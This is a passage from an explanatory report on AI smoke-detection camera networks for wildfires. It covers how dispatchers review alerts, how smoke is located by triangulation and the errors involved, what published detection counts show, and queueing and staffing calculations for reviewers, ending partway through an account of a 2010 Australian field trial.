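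RAND's Patrick Roberts pointed out in the Los Angeles Times that even an accurate detection leaves all of these choices to be made. How likely a fire must be to justify sending an engine depends on how much harm would come from sending one needlessly or from failing to send one to a real fire.

When a dispatcher decides to monitor a plume instead of sending an engine, somebody has to keep watching it, and dispatchers who are busy answering calls could easily stop. A written rule could guard against this, for example by setting a time after which the center sends an engine unless the smoke has cleared.

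Each agency would probably set such a rule itself. The National Interagency Fire Center's *California Interagency Standards for Resource Mobilization* (2025) helps the state's fire agencies coordinate dispatching, but it is subject to each signatory's own policies and procedures. The descriptions of CAL FIRE's review come mostly from officials talking to reporters. They are good evidence of what staff are supposed to do, but weaker evidence of what happens when multiple flags and calls arrive at once.

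### Jackson Hole and Canberra

Jackson Hole Fire and EMS in Wyoming, a much smaller agency than CAL FIRE, started with two AI detection cameras in 2026. They cover the land near two ski areas on the edge of the community. When a camera detects a wildfire, an alert goes to a dispatch center, where a person verifies it before any responder is notified, according to Wyoming Public Media's *AI wildfire detection cameras in Jackson act as modern fire towers*.

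The article doesn't make clear whether the dispatch center belongs to local government or to ALERTWest, the vendor. A local dispatcher could send an engine immediately, while a vendor's employee would have to pass the alert on.

By the time of the article, the department had received one alert, for a real grass fire on private property, a minute before the 911 call. Raymond Lane, a deputy chief, found the lack of false alerts encouraging. But one alert is very little evidence about the false-alarm rate, and the verification step would have kept at least some false flags from reaching him. Review can also easily use up a one-minute lead. If verification had taken two minutes longer, the 911 call would have come first.

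Around Canberra, the reviewers are people who used to watch for smoke from fire towers. The Australian Capital Territory's Rural Fire Service originally put cameras on the towers to reduce the risks to these operators. Each tower has a rotating "guard" camera and a "sentry" camera that an operator can point and zoom remotely. Software searches the images, and the operators look more closely at anything of concern.

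Before a truck leaves, these operators can assess not only whether the plume is smoke but also its color and height, the wind, the terrain and how hard the fire will be to reach, according to the ACT Emergency Services Agency's *Canberra's bushfire safety enhanced by emerging technology*. Andrew Beer, one of the operators, says that this avoids unnecessary callouts. That matters a lot because most of the service's firefighters are volunteers, who have to leave work or family for each callout.

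At first the software flagged dust, the sunrise and the sunset every day. Rohan Scott, the service's chief officer, says the software raises fewer false alarms now that his staff have confirmed or rejected so many of its detections. He gives no figures, and the agency's article doesn't mention any fires that the operators wrongly dismissed.

### Knowing the area and answering the phone

Local knowledge is the usual argument for agency review. Using it would have helped on Sonoma County's first day with the software, when the difficulty was knowing which smoke mattered. County staff knew about the vineyards' burn season when they switched the software on in March, but the county had no step for applying that knowledge before alerts reached the fire chiefs. Wallis said that they hadn't taken into account how effective the software would be.

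The command center's authority to act is a stronger argument for review there, at least for remote fires at night. At Auburn, the center that accepted the AI's flag could already send engines without waking a fire chief for permission. CAL FIRE battalion chief Brent Pascua told the Los Angeles Times that in a few cases crews have put out a fire without ever receiving a 911 call about it.

Dispatchers also have many other duties. The Fresno County Fire Protection District's *Emergency Command Center* describes a center that handles more than 20,000 emergency incidents in its area and serves thirteen other emergency agencies besides CAL FIRE and the district itself. Wallis told Route Fifty that Sonoma's dispatchers weren't looking at the camera screens most of the time because they had to answer the phone and send crews. An alarm and a red screen solve the problem of noticing a flag, but they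 don't give a dispatcher who is talking to a caller any more time to examine it.

Whether the software saves work therefore depends on what staff did before they had it. Nathan Menth, a former fire captain at Grass Valley, told Kauffman that it freed up hours of staff time, which makes sense for a center that used to pay someone to turn cameras. Sonoma's dispatchers had mostly not been watching the cameras, so each alert added a task.

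An agency can assign the review to staff other than call-takers and still keep its local knowledge and authority. Canberra's tower operators work for the fire service, and their job is to look for smoke. Similarly, CAL FIRE's intelligence centers, such as the one in Riverside, receive the same flags as its command centers. A second center is useful when the first is busy, but both need to know which one is responsible for answering, or each may assume that the other has already looked.

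## Locating the smoke: geometry and accuracy tests

Crews need a location to drive to, but a single camera image shows only the smoke's direction. To work out the smoke's position, the reviewer also needs either a terrain model or the smoke's direction from a second camera.

### Crossing two bearings

A bearing is a direction in degrees clockwise from true north, so east is 90 and west is 270. Software calculates the smoke's bearing from the direction the camera was facing and where the smoke appears in the frame. During the 2021 pilot that EPRI reported, Pano AI added a bearing scale, a compass and a map view to help users see which way they were looking.

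Suppose camera 1 stands at (*x*₁, *y*₁) on a map grid, with *x* running east and *y* running north, and the smoke is at bearing *θ*₁. Camera 2 stands at (*x*₂, *y*₂), and from there the bearing is *θ*₂. The distance from camera 1 to the smoke is

*d* = [(*x*₂ − *x*₁) cos *θ*₂ − (*y*₂ − *y*₁) sin *θ*₂] / sin(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)

and the smoke is at (*x*₁ + *d* sin *θ*₁, *y*₁ + *d* cos *θ*₁).

If camera 2 is 16 km due east of camera 1, the spacing Pano AI recommended in the pilot, and the bearings are 45 and 315 degrees, then *d* is 11.3 km and the smoke is 8 km east and 8 km north of camera 1. A negative distance means the crossing point is behind the camera, so the two bearings can't belong to the same smoke.

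With three or more cameras, the lines of sight to the smoke rarely all meet at one point, which leaves several candidate positions. *DashCam Video* (2025), which locates roadside objects from a moving vehicle, takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the candidates. The same method would work for smoke.

### How a small error grows

A bearing can be wrong because the system has the wrong direction for the camera or because the software marked the wrong part of the image. *Challenges Autonomous Wildfire Geolocation* lists both problems, along with errors in the camera's recorded position.

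An error in the bearing swings the whole line around the camera. At 20 km, half a degree moves the line sideways by about 175 m (20,000 m × 0.0087, which is half a degree in radians). The calculated position then slides along the other camera's line by

distance × angular error ÷ sine of the crossing angle

The table shows how far a half-degree error in one bearing moves the estimated position when the smoke is equally far from both cameras. The position moves by the same 175 m if the lines cross at 90 degrees, and by about 675 m if they cross at 15 degrees.

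| Distance to smoke | Distance between cameras | Crossing angle | Location error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 28 km | 90° | 175 m |
| 20 km | 16 km | 47° | 240 m |
| 20 km | 5 km | 15° | 675 m |
| 40 km | 16 km | 23° | 890 m |

With cameras 16 km apart, doubling the distance to the smoke nearly quadruples the position error, because the same bearing error shifts the line further sideways and the lines cross at a narrower angle. A system that can see smoke 40 km away on a clear day therefore locates it much less precisely at that range than at shorter ones. Errors in both bearings can increase the position error further. In the table's third row, half-degree errors in opposite directions would move the position by about 1.3 km.

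A fire almost directly between two cameras is also hard to triangulate, since the two lines nearly coincide.

Two cameras at the same site can't triangulate a distant fire because they see it along practically the same line, so the number of cameras in a network overstates the number of useful views. Santa Barbara County has 28 AI cameras at 16 sites, usually one that rotates and one that watches a high-risk zone, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. ALERTCalifornia's nearly 1,300 cameras share 699 sites, according to *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending*. The paper estimates that about half of California's 2024 ignitions were within 10 km of a camera, but the share within 10 km of two camera sites is presumably much smaller.

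### One camera and a terrain model

Lookouts in fire towers have long had the same problem. Many use an Osborne Firefinder, a sighting instrument with dials for compass direction and vertical angle. Chester, O'Leary and Shotwell write in *Fire Location from a Single Osborne Firefinder and a DEM* that lookouts rarely used the vertical angle, relying instead on landmarks and experience or on a sighting from a second tower. The paper's method combines the vertical angle with a digital elevation model, a grid of ground heights, to calculate a fire's location from one sighting.

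*Evaluation of three fire detection systems* (Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) describes how camera software locates smoke by projecting a ray from the camera through the base of the plume to where it meets the modeled ground. Two of the tested systems, FireWatch and Forest Watch, could do this for any point in the frame. With the third, EYEfi, an operator first had to center the camera on the fire.

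The fire's distance is hard to calculate accurately because the ray usually meets the ground at a very shallow angle. From a camera 600 m above a plain, a fire 20 km away is only 1.7 degrees below the horizontal. An error of 0.1 degrees sideways moves the calculated position by 35 m, but the same error upward moves it 1.2 km farther away.

This method fails badly in two situations:

- **The fire is behind a ridge.** The camera can see only the smoke that has risen above the ridge. The ray through the lowest visible smoke passes over the fire and meets the ground somewhere beyond it.
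- **Someone marks the wrong point as the plume's base.** If the reviewer or the software marks smoke 100 m above the fire in the example, the ray reaches the ground 4 km too far away.

In both cases the direction is right but the distance is too long. A crew that finds nothing at the reported position should therefore look back along the line toward the camera.

Errors in the elevation model matter most when the ray grazes a ridge, because an error of a few meters can determine whether the calculated position is on the crest or in the next valley. *Unmanned Aerial Systems for Wildland and Forest Fires* (2020), a survey of drone research, recommends combining views from several aircraft to reduce such errors.

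### Accuracy in tests

The most detailed measurements are old. In a 2009 test cited by Matthews and colleagues, EYEfi's single-camera method was accurate to 150 m with 95% confidence at a range of 15 km. A sideways error of that size is about 0.6 degrees. The test measured how well the system matched a point in the camera's view to a point on the map, presumably with plainly visible targets, so it shows the method's accuracy when the operator aims at the right place.

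Smoke was harder to locate. In a 2010 Australian trial, Matthews and colleagues compared the positions operators reported for fires near Tumut in New South Wales and in the Otway Ranges in Victoria with the true ones.

| | Research burns, Tumut | Agency burns, Tumut | Agency burns and one wildfire, Otways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower observer | 0.1–1.4 km | 0–1.8 km | Not compared |
| EYEfi | 0.1 km (one fire) | Mostly 0.2 km or less, one error of 4.4 km | No fires located |
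| FireWatch | 0.1–0.8 km | 0–18.1 km | 0–10 km |
| Forest Watch | 0.1–0.3 km | 0–8 km | 0–4.3 km |

Forest Watch's 8 km error comes from the researchers' table of results. Their text gives its largest error near Tumut as 3 km.

In most cases the cameras located fires about as accurately as the human observer in the tower. But all three systems were sometimes off by 4 to 18 km, which the researchers attributed to operators or software targeting places behind the fires. FireWatch's largest error was for a burn less than 5 km from the tower. The tower observer located the same burn to within 200 m.

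Triangulation greatly improved location accuracy. In the Otways, FireWatch's largest errors were for burns visible from only one tower, and it accurately located every fire it could triangulate. FireWatch misplaced one burn near Anglesea by 10 km, and Forest Watch misplaced it by 4.3 km. Both companies had cameras on the same towers, so the terrain may have caused both errors.

The researchers counted any position inside a burn's perimeter as having zero error, and some of the burns were very large. If the largest, at 1,075 hectares, were round, it would be 3.7 km across, so a position with a zero in the table could be well over a kilometer from where the fire started.

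Matthews and colleagues also write that triangulation errors should be smaller than the fire. This is plausible for burns of that size but not for a new fire 10 m across, since a half-degree error in bearing at 20 km shifts the estimated location by 175 m.

In March 2010, during the trial, Safety Solutions' *Fire Fighting Technologies ForestWatch bushfire early detection system* (2010) reported the supplier's claim that Forest Watch alerted crews to a fire's "exact location". Similar language is still common. WSOC TV's *AI technology helps firefighters detect wildfires before 911 calls* (2026) reports that California's cameras help pinpoint a fire's "exact coordinates". Mori writes that ALERTCalifornia's system compares camera angles and verifies the location before it sends an alert. Neither article gives the location error in meters.

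Today's systems probably locate smoke more accurately in routine cases. EYEfi's camera in the trial produced frames of only 720 by 576 pixels, and terrain data has since improved. ALERTCalifornia has laser measurements covering nearly 98,000 square miles, which could provide a detailed elevation model. But ridges still block the view of even a sharper camera, so gross errors like those of 2010 can still occur wherever only one camera has a view.

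### What the reviewer adds

All three systems in the trial let operators correct a location by hand, but that helps only if the operator notices that it's wrong.

Landmarks are one way to notice an error in the calculated position. If smoke hides part of a hill, the smoke is in front of that hill, and a calculated position on the far side is suspect. If a ridge cuts off the bottom of the plume, the fire is behind the ridge. Matthews and colleagues thought that operators with local knowledge would probably catch large errors by comparing the map with landmarks in the image, although they didn't test this in the trial. A distant analyst could make the same comparison with a good map, but would have to learn the landmarks first.

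Finding the base of a plume often takes more than one frame. The top of the plume drifts with the wind while its source moves much more slowly, so a sequence of images helps trace the smoke back to the ground. FireWatch operators could direct the camera back to the same spot every 20 to 30 seconds.

This also matters for triangulation, because both bearings have to point to the same part of the plume. *Distant Object Localisation from Noisy Image Segmentation Sequences* (2025) tests ways of locating smoke from a drone's moving camera and notes that smoke clouds can take almost any shape. Its methods estimate the center of the target, which could be far downwind of the fire if the plume has drifted a long way.

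The reviewer can also look for a second camera that shows the smoke. Triangulation with FireWatch depended on the operator recognizing that another tower could see it. Sonoma County's dispatchers routinely used a second view. CAL FIRE analyst Matthew Turner told KIEM-TV that his unit in northern California can move the cameras.

A second camera can check a position calculated from the first. EYEfi's software could choose the camera with the best line of sight to a point on the map and turn it toward that point. If that camera has a clear view of the spot and shows no smoke, the calculated position is probably wrong.

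### One fire or several

One fire can produce many flags, because several cameras pick up the plume and each camera flags it again on later rotations. Someone has to recognize these flags as a single incident.

A crossing point doesn't prove that two flags show the same fire, because bearings to different fires can also cross. If two cameras each see the same two plumes, their bearings can cross at four points, only two of which have a fire. A bearing from a third camera usually rules out the false points. Otherwise, the reviewer has to compare the plumes' color, shape and time of appearance.

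Fires close to one another were a problem in the 2010 trial. On March 16 and 17, foresters near Tumut lit many windrows, long piles of logging debris, in quick succession. The camera operators were unsure how to report so many plumes in a small area. The tower observer, who knew the plantation very well, could tell most of them apart and assign them to separate sections of the forest. In Victoria, the researchers thought that two burns on opposite sides of a road would have looked like one.

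Shift changes can also create duplicate reports. Matthews and colleagues recommended a handover procedure so that the next operator wouldn't report the same fire again.

When the images leave real doubt about whether two flags show the same fire, it seems safer to keep them separate until another camera or someone on the ground can resolve it. A duplicate report may waste a crew's time, but merging two fires into one report could leave one of them without a crew.

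### Sending crews to an uncertain location

An error of 175 m may not matter much, since a crew that close can often see or smell the smoke. An error of 4 km can place the reported fire in the wrong valley, with a different access road, or on land that another agency protects.

A wrong location can also make the check against burn permits unreliable. During the permit season in Victoria, 22 of FireWatch's 217 reports matched neither a permit nor a tower sighting. Matthews and colleagues list a misplaced detection or permit as one possible reason, along with missing permit records and false alarms. A dispatcher with the wrong position could mistake a farmer's permitted burn for a wildfire or, worse, dismiss a wildfire because it appeared to be in the farmer's field.

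Kastner said in an American Society of Civil Engineers article (ASCE, 2024) that responders to one fire dispatched "higher-value resources" sooner because they were confident about the threat. She wasn't talking specifically about location, but a dispatcher would presumably also hesitate to commit scarce crews without knowing which valley to send them to.

When only one camera has a view, the alert should show the bearing line and the part of it where the smoke probably is, even if the software can calculate a single point. For distant burns, the tower observer at Tumut similarly gave a bearing, a range of 20 to 25 km, and the name of a forest and a nearby road, which defined an area of about 8 by 4 km. That's imprecise, but a crew would know to expect a search, which they wouldn't if they were given exact-looking coordinates that were 4 km off.

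The second bearing can come from the road as well as from a mountaintop. A caller or an engine crew on the way can report the direction of the smoke from a known point. The phone app *Smoke Point* combines such sightings with camera images to triangulate fires and shows bounds on the uncertainty, according to its App Store listing. *FireLoc* combines ground cameras with terrain data at ranges of over 1,000 m, which could help once someone is fairly close.

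Satellites are a weaker substitute when fires are small. FWPA's *Scoping an Automated Forest Fire Detection and Suppression Framework* (2025), a report for Australia's forestry industry, judged DEA Hotspots the best free satellite service. But it found that the service's sensors couldn't detect small fires and that detection within an hour was still a long way off.

A drone or aircraft can determine the fire's location if one is available. A camera pointing straight down from above the fire avoids the long, shallow ray, and the aircraft's GPS position gives the coordinates.

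## Alert volume, review time and staffing: operating records and a worked calculation

A reviewer can take a minute or more to check the smoke's position against landmarks or turn a second camera toward it, and may not have time to do so when many other flags are waiting. The organizations that run camera networks report large numbers of images processed and fires detected, but publish much less about how people review the flags.

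### From 8 million images to 100 alerts

In September 2023, DigitalPath, the company that developed California's detection software, was processing almost 8 million images a day and reducing them to about 100 alerts, according to Caulfield's *How AI Helps Fight Wildfires in California*. That is about one alert for every 80,000 images. Nobody had reviewed these alerts yet. A single alert could cover many images because the software sent one notification when several cameras showed the same fire.

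Caulfield also gives a range of 50 to 300 events a day, so 100 was probably a typical daily count. The images came from more than 1,000 cameras mostly in California and thousands more elsewhere in the country, so some of the alerts may have been for fires in other states.

Later image counts don't form a trend. Yee's *From Embers to Algorithms* gave 8 million to 16 million a day in early 2024. The article was about an interview with Ethan Higgins, DigitalPath's system architect, on Nvidia's AI Podcast. Falko Kuester, who helps run ALERTCalifornia, told KBIA in May 2026 that the figure was 10 million, and three months later Mori gave more than 7 million. People are presumably counting different things. If 1,200 cameras each took 12 photographs per two-minute rotation, they would produce about 10.4 million a day. But ALERTCalifornia's director, Neal Driscoll, gives six photographs per rotation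 in Axis' *Fighting damaging wildfires with smart technology*, which would halve the total.

Reviewers see only what the AI flags, so the total number of images matters little to them. In the podcast interview that Yee describes, Higgins said the problem was less about detecting a fire in a picture than about "making a manageable amount of data to handle".

### How many fires the networks count

Counts of detected fires come from the organizations that run or use the cameras. Brian York of CAL FIRE gave the 2024 figures in Government Technology's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911*. Phillip SeLegue, the agency's intelligence chief, gave two different figures for 2025, one to the camera manufacturer Axis and one to KBIA. Ya Libnan's *While families sleep, AI helps firefighters spot the first signs of danger* (2026) repeats ALERTCalifornia's count for its first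 season with the software. None of these sources explains how the detections were matched with 911 calls.

| Period | Fires detected | Detected before a 911 call or public report | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two months, summer 2023 | Not given | 77 | CAL FIRE, in the Los Angeles Times |
| First season, 2023 | More than 1,200 | More than 30% | ALERTCalifornia, in Ya Libnan |
| 2024 | 1,668 | 636 (38%) | CAL FIRE, in Government Technology |
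| 2025 | 3,600 | More than 50% | CAL FIRE, in Axis |
| 2025 | Not given | 915 | CAL FIRE, in KBIA |
| 2025, whole US | 725 | Not given | Pano AI, in the Los Angeles Times |

The 2024 figures are the most useful, because York also gave a total of 7,553 wildfires in CAL FIRE's jurisdiction. The cameras detected 22% of those fires, and detected 8% of the total before callers reported them. Many of the other 5,885 must have burned where no camera could see them, but the software could have missed some and reviewers could have wrongly dismissed others. York's figures don't separate these three groups.

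SeLegue's two figures for 2025 are hard to reconcile, because more than half of 3,600 is over 1,800, about twice 915. The 915 may cover only wildfires in CAL FIRE's own jurisdiction. If 915 is half of those, the total would be 1,830, not far above the 1,668 of the year before. The 3,600 would then include fires that other agencies handled, or smoke that wasn't from a wildfire.

Other accounts of the 3,600 figure leave it unclear what was counted. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California* gives it as the number of incidents in which ALERTCalifornia "supported response efforts", which could include fires that someone had already reported. CAL FIRE's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion* gives the figure without a year, so a reader could take it for a running total. The apparent doubling from 2024 to 2025 may therefore be partly due to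 a change in what people counted.

Infobae, citing the New York Times, reports that AI has been the first to identify 51% of the state's fires since 2023. This is probably a share of the fires that cameras detected. It can't be a share of all fires if cameras were the first to detect only 8% of CAL FIRE's wildfires in 2024. Even as a share of camera-detected fires, the figure fits 2025 better than 2023 or 2024.

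The 725 fires Pano AI detected average about two a day across the country. Climate Central puts the company's network at nearly 1,000 cameras in 10 western states, which would mean less than one detected fire per camera per year. ALERTCalifornia averaged about 1.4 per camera in 2024. Reviewers therefore rarely see a fire on any given camera, and people can miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

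### The share of alerts that are fires

By a rough calculation, fewer than 5% of the software's alerts were for wildfires. This assumes 100 alerts a day, or about 36,500 a year, and one alert for each of the 1,668 fires that cameras picked up in 2024.

The true share could be very different. The figure of 100 alerts a day is from September 2023, in the middle of fire season, while the fire count covers all of 2024, after developers had had more time to improve the software. DigitalPath also counted alerts from its whole network, while York counted only wildfires in CAL FIRE's jurisdiction, so an alert for a permitted burn or another agency's fire would be in DigitalPath's count but not York's. The share would be 1.5% with 300 alerts a day, and about 20% with 50 alerts a day and the 3,600 fires reported for 2025.

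CAL FIRE's first results look much better, presumably because watchstanders had rejected most of the flags before the count. Of the 128 incidents it learned of before any 911 call, 77 were fires. The test recorded only about two such incidents a day over two months. If all 21 command centers together received 100 alerts a day, the six in the test would have received nearly 30.

The published counts leave out four figures that an agency would need to plan its own review:

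- how many flags reviewers reject
- how many of those rejections turn out to be wrong
- how long a review takes, both typically and in the slowest cases
- how many reviewers are on duty at different hours and seasons

Pano AI must have some of this information, because its August job notice, *Operations Analyst* (2026), was for someone to forecast staffing from "historical incident volume, seasonality, and throughput data". Throughput presumably means the number of flags reviewers get through in a given time. Customers would learn more about the review from published throughput data than from another count of detected fires.

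### Filling one seat

An agency that wants one reviewer on duty at all times must cover 8,760 hours a year. A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year after vacation, sick leave and training, so the agency needs 8,760 ÷ 1,800 = 4.9 employees, or about five. Keeping two reviewers on duty takes about ten.

A longer workweek reduces the number of people needed to cover a seat. CAL FIRE lists a 66-hour workweek for its firefighters, or 3,432 hours a year before leave, so three people could nearly cover one seat. That schedule may not apply to the staff who review flags, and watching a screen for that long is different work from waiting at a fire station for a call.

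An agency that gets one flag a night needs the same five people as one that gets a hundred, because this calculation doesn't depend on the number of flags. Without them, its system works only part of the day. Matthews and colleagues reported that EYEfi had nobody on duty for the two research burns that took place at night during the 2010 Australian trial.

Each command center in California may have little review work. Spread evenly over 21 centers, 100 alerts a day is about five per center. At 90 seconds each, they would take a reviewer just over seven minutes a day. Giving every center a dedicated reviewer around the clock would take about 100 people, who would spend nearly all their time waiting, so it makes sense that CAL FIRE gives the task to staff already on duty.

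A single statewide room could handle the same alerts with one or two seats, but it would have the drawbacks of a distant vendor monitoring center.

### A queue with one reviewer or two

The number of flags starts to matter when they arrive nearly as fast as one person can review them. Suppose a single reviewer receives 30 flags an hour and takes an average of 90 seconds on each, so they can review up to 40 an hour.

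The 90 seconds is an assumption, because published accounts give only vague times. Climate Central reports that Pano AI's analysts alert fire agencies "often within minutes", which includes any time the flag spent waiting for review. A reviewer who wants to see the smoke move must also wait for the camera's next frame. In the pilot that EPRI reported, that frame came a minute later, so 90 seconds would leave half a minute to study it. ALERTCalifornia's cameras take two minutes to return to the same view, but according to Infobae each site also has a camera that emergency staff can steer and zoom, so a reviewer needn't wait for the next pass.

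If a flag arrived exactly every two minutes and each review took exactly 90 seconds, no flag would ever wait. Real flags arrive unevenly, and some are harder to judge than others. The simplest queueing model assumes that flags arrive at random, independently of one another, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. Let *λ* be the number of flags arriving per hour and *μ* the number one reviewer can finish per hour. The mean wait, in hours, before a review begins is

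one reviewer: *λ* ÷ [*μ*(*μ* − *λ*)]

two reviewers sharing a queue: *λ*² ÷ [*μ*(4*μ*² − *λ*²)]

With *λ* = 30 and *μ* = 40, the mean wait is 0.075 hours, or 4.5 minutes, with one reviewer and about 15 seconds with two. Adding the second reviewer halves each person's workload but cuts the wait by a factor of about 18, because a flag waits only when both reviewers are busy.

| Flags per hour | Share of time one reviewer is busy | Mean wait, one reviewer | Mean wait, two reviewers |
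|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 30 seconds | 1 second |
| 20 | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 30 | 75% | 4.5 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 36 | 90% | 13.5 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 60 | Cannot keep up | Grows until the rush ends | 1.9 minutes |

Six more flags an hour would triple the wait for review, even though the reviewer is now busy only 75% of the time.

Some flags also wait much longer than the mean. With one reviewer and 30 flags an hour, the reviewer starts on a quarter of the flags immediately, but about one in seven waits more than ten minutes. With two reviewers, about one in eleven waits more than a minute.

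How much a delay matters depends on how soon someone would have called 911. Near Grass Valley on September 11, 2023, the software flagged a fire at 5:19 a.m. and the first call came at 6:01, according to Ya Libnan. A 4.5-minute delay would have left most of that 42-minute lead, but it would have erased the one-minute lead in Jackson Hole. Arizona Public Service meteorologist Cindy Kobold told the Associated Press that Pano AI's alerts arrive about 45 minutes before the first 911 call on average, the Los Angeles Times reported.

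The model overestimates waits in some ways. If every review took exactly 90 seconds, the mean wait with one reviewer would be half as long. A reviewer who is waiting for the next frame can also start on another flag. But the model's assumption about how flags arrive makes it underestimate waits, and this error is probably more serious.

### Why the busiest hours set the staffing

On an average day, one person could review all of California's alerts. A hundred alerts a day is about four an hour, which would keep a reviewer busy 10% of the time, and the average wait would be about ten seconds. On a day with 300 alerts, the top of DigitalPath's range, half might arrive within five hours. At that rate of 30 an hour, the average wait would rise to 4.5 minutes.

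An average over the whole day would hide these long waits because it includes many quiet hours. Half of that day's alerts, and perhaps more than half of its fires, would fall in the five hours when review is slow. Staffing should therefore be based on the wait in the busiest hours that an agency is willing to plan for.

Flags also arrive in clusters, which violates the model's assumption that they are independent. A fog bank can trigger many cameras within minutes, smoke from a large fire can drift across several cameras' views, and a lightning storm can start several fires at once. If 20 flags arrive together and each review takes 90 seconds, a single reviewer won't reach the last one for nearly half an hour. Two reviewers would reach it in about 14 minutes. Grouping flags from the same fire helps, but not when there are 20 separate plumes, and fog in ten valleys may look like ten incidents.

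Daily volume can vary widely. For the 2010 trial in Victoria, Matthews and colleagues list 85 new burns that Forest Watch reported between April 6 and May 9, and 34 of those reports came on two consecutive days. The reports, mostly of private burns, had already passed review, so they show only part of the operators' workload. Alerts in Australia's Green Triangle rose more sharply, from less than one a day to about 39 during burn season.

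People under pressure also reduce their own workload. On March 23, 2010, the tower observer near Tumut stopped reporting farmers' stubble burns to concentrate on another fire. This was reasonable because the observer knew which smoke was harmless, but a reviewer who knew the area less well could ignore a wildfire by doing the same.

It is better to sort a long queue so that a flag near houses on a windy day comes before one over damp fields. Sorting only by the software's certainty is riskier, because new fires often produce thin smoke, which may get a low score and end up at the back.

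Adding staff only for the busy hours can be fairly cheap. A second reviewer for eight hours a day over a 120-day fire season adds 960 hours, about half of one full-time job, compared with 8,760 hours for a second reviewer around the clock all year. It is difficult to find a trained person who wants half a job, but this is easier for a large organization that can move people between tasks.

### Cameras per operator in 2010 and now

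Older systems had simple staffing rules. A FireWatch operator could monitor five to eight sensors, based on experience in Europe, and a Forest Watch workstation could handle up to eight cameras, according to Matthews and colleagues. Germany then had 178 FireWatch towers and 22 control rooms, or about eight towers per room.

ALERTCalifornia has nearly 1,300 cameras, or about 62 per command center. If each operator watched five to eight cameras, the network would need between 160 and 260 operators on duty at once. At five people for each seat, that is a staff of roughly 800 to 1,300. Each site pairs a rotating camera with one that people steer, so only about half of the cameras scan continuously. Covering only those would still take roughly 400 to 650 people.

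The difference in cameras per operator doesn't show that California has too few reviewers. Cameras per operator is only a proxy for flags per operator, and the number of flags depends heavily on the software. With 100 alerts a day from 1,000 cameras, the average camera produces one alert every ten days, so an operator with eight cameras would see less than one a day. The European operators presumably had many more flags to check.

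FireWatch customers could also choose their workload directly by setting the maximum number of false alarms the software would produce in a day. An agency with a small staff might be tempted to set a low limit, but the software would then miss more fires.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Wildfire Smoke Detection System*, instead accept some false alarms in order to catch more fires, because staff on duty check each detection from their Chinese system, which they tested on 1,200 cameras. The researchers warn that more false alarms add significantly to the staff's workload. An agency comparing systems should therefore ask how many flags one reviewer gets in the busiest hour, at the sensitivity the vendor used for its accuracy figures.

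### Who does the reviewing, and what it costs

Pano AI's job notices suggest that contractors do at least some of its reviewing. An operations analyst would work with outside companies "on and off shore", compare their performance, and visit their sites abroad. The company was also adding "review vendors" and planning its staffing for peak wildfire season.

Pano AI's job notice *Director of Call Center* (2025) offered $168,000 to $200,000 a year and required at least seven years of leadership in customer service, including two working with partner companies in Asia. It didn't list fire experience as a requirement. Pano AI's undated notice *Incident Analysis and Community Engagement Associate* describes the job as ideal for a former wildland fire dispatcher, but the associate would review alerts that the Intelligence Center had already issued, to decide which were relevant to utilities.

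Some of the fire expertise may come in only after the first review, although the analyst and director notices don't rule out former firefighters among the first reviewers. Contract reviewers in Asia can cover the American night during their own working day, and a contractor with other clients can add people for fire season more easily than a small company can. A customer who values the analysts' judgment should still ask who employs them and how they learn to tell a farmer's burn from a wildfire. The notices don't give shift lengths, reviewer pay, training hours or a target review time.

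The cost of review is also hard to find in public budgets. CAL FIRE reported in 2023 that it had invested $20,277,000 in ALERTCalifornia over four years and would add $3,516,000. The total is close to the figure *Government Technology* gave for 2019 to 2024, which was at least $24 million. The California bill *AB 307* proposed reserving $10 million for the camera system out of $25 million for fire detection technology. These amounts are for the network or for technology in general, with no separate figure for the people who check the flags.

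The program's annual budget can reach $14 million, according to Infobae, or about $10,800 per camera. Pano AI charges roughly $50,000 a year per camera, according to the Los Angeles Times, but that price includes the analysts, while California's reviewers are presumably on CAL FIRE's payroll. If each reviewer cost a hypothetical $100,000 a year in pay and benefits, filling one seat around the clock would cost about $500,000 a year. Filling one dedicated seat at each of the 21 command centers would then cost about $10.5 million a year, three quarters of the camera program's $14 million budget.

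## Field trials that compared reviewers with known fires

Researchers can measure how many real fires reviewers reject by lighting the fires themselves. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, did this in 2010 for the Bushfire Cooperative Research Centre, in the trial that produced the location errors described earlier. The trial is unusual because its records partly separate the fires the software missed from those that people dismissed.

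The Australian government wanted the systems tested after the Black Saturday fires of February 2009. Timberbiz, a forestry news outlet, reported an estimated cost of A$3 million.

### Secret fires near Tumut

The companies put their cameras on the Mount Tumorrama fire tower near Tumut. FireWatch and Forest Watch used software to flag smoke, and their operators decided which flags to report. FireWatch staffed a control room at Deakin University in Victoria around the clock, and its staff also ran a workstation in Tumut during the research fires. Forest Watch's operators worked in Sydney. The third system, EYEfi, had no automatic smoke detection at the time.

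The benchmark was an experienced observer in the same tower, who worked from 9 a.m. to about 5 p.m. between March 16 and 26. Neither the observer nor the camera operators knew where or when the researchers would light fires. Crews didn't announce the fires by radio, and the observer reported sightings by telephone so that camera operators in Tumut wouldn't overhear. On three days, a CSIRO researcher sat in the tower to check the observer's records. The companies couldn't add reports afterwards.

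Matthews and colleagues lit 12 research fires. Six were in forest, 12 to 21 km from the tower, and each began as a spot about half a meter wide. The other six were stationary fires in two patches of dead blackberry bushes and four windrows of logging debris.

| Research fires | Lit | Observer saw | FireWatch software flagged | FireWatch operators reported | Forest Watch operators reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
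| Forest | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Blackberry patches | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Windrows by day | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Windrows at night | 2 | 2 (next morning) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

The observer saw every forest fire within 25 minutes of ignition. FireWatch's operators reported only one, 35 minutes after the observer did, when the fire was five times larger. Neither company's operators reported another forest fire that burned a hectare over about a day.

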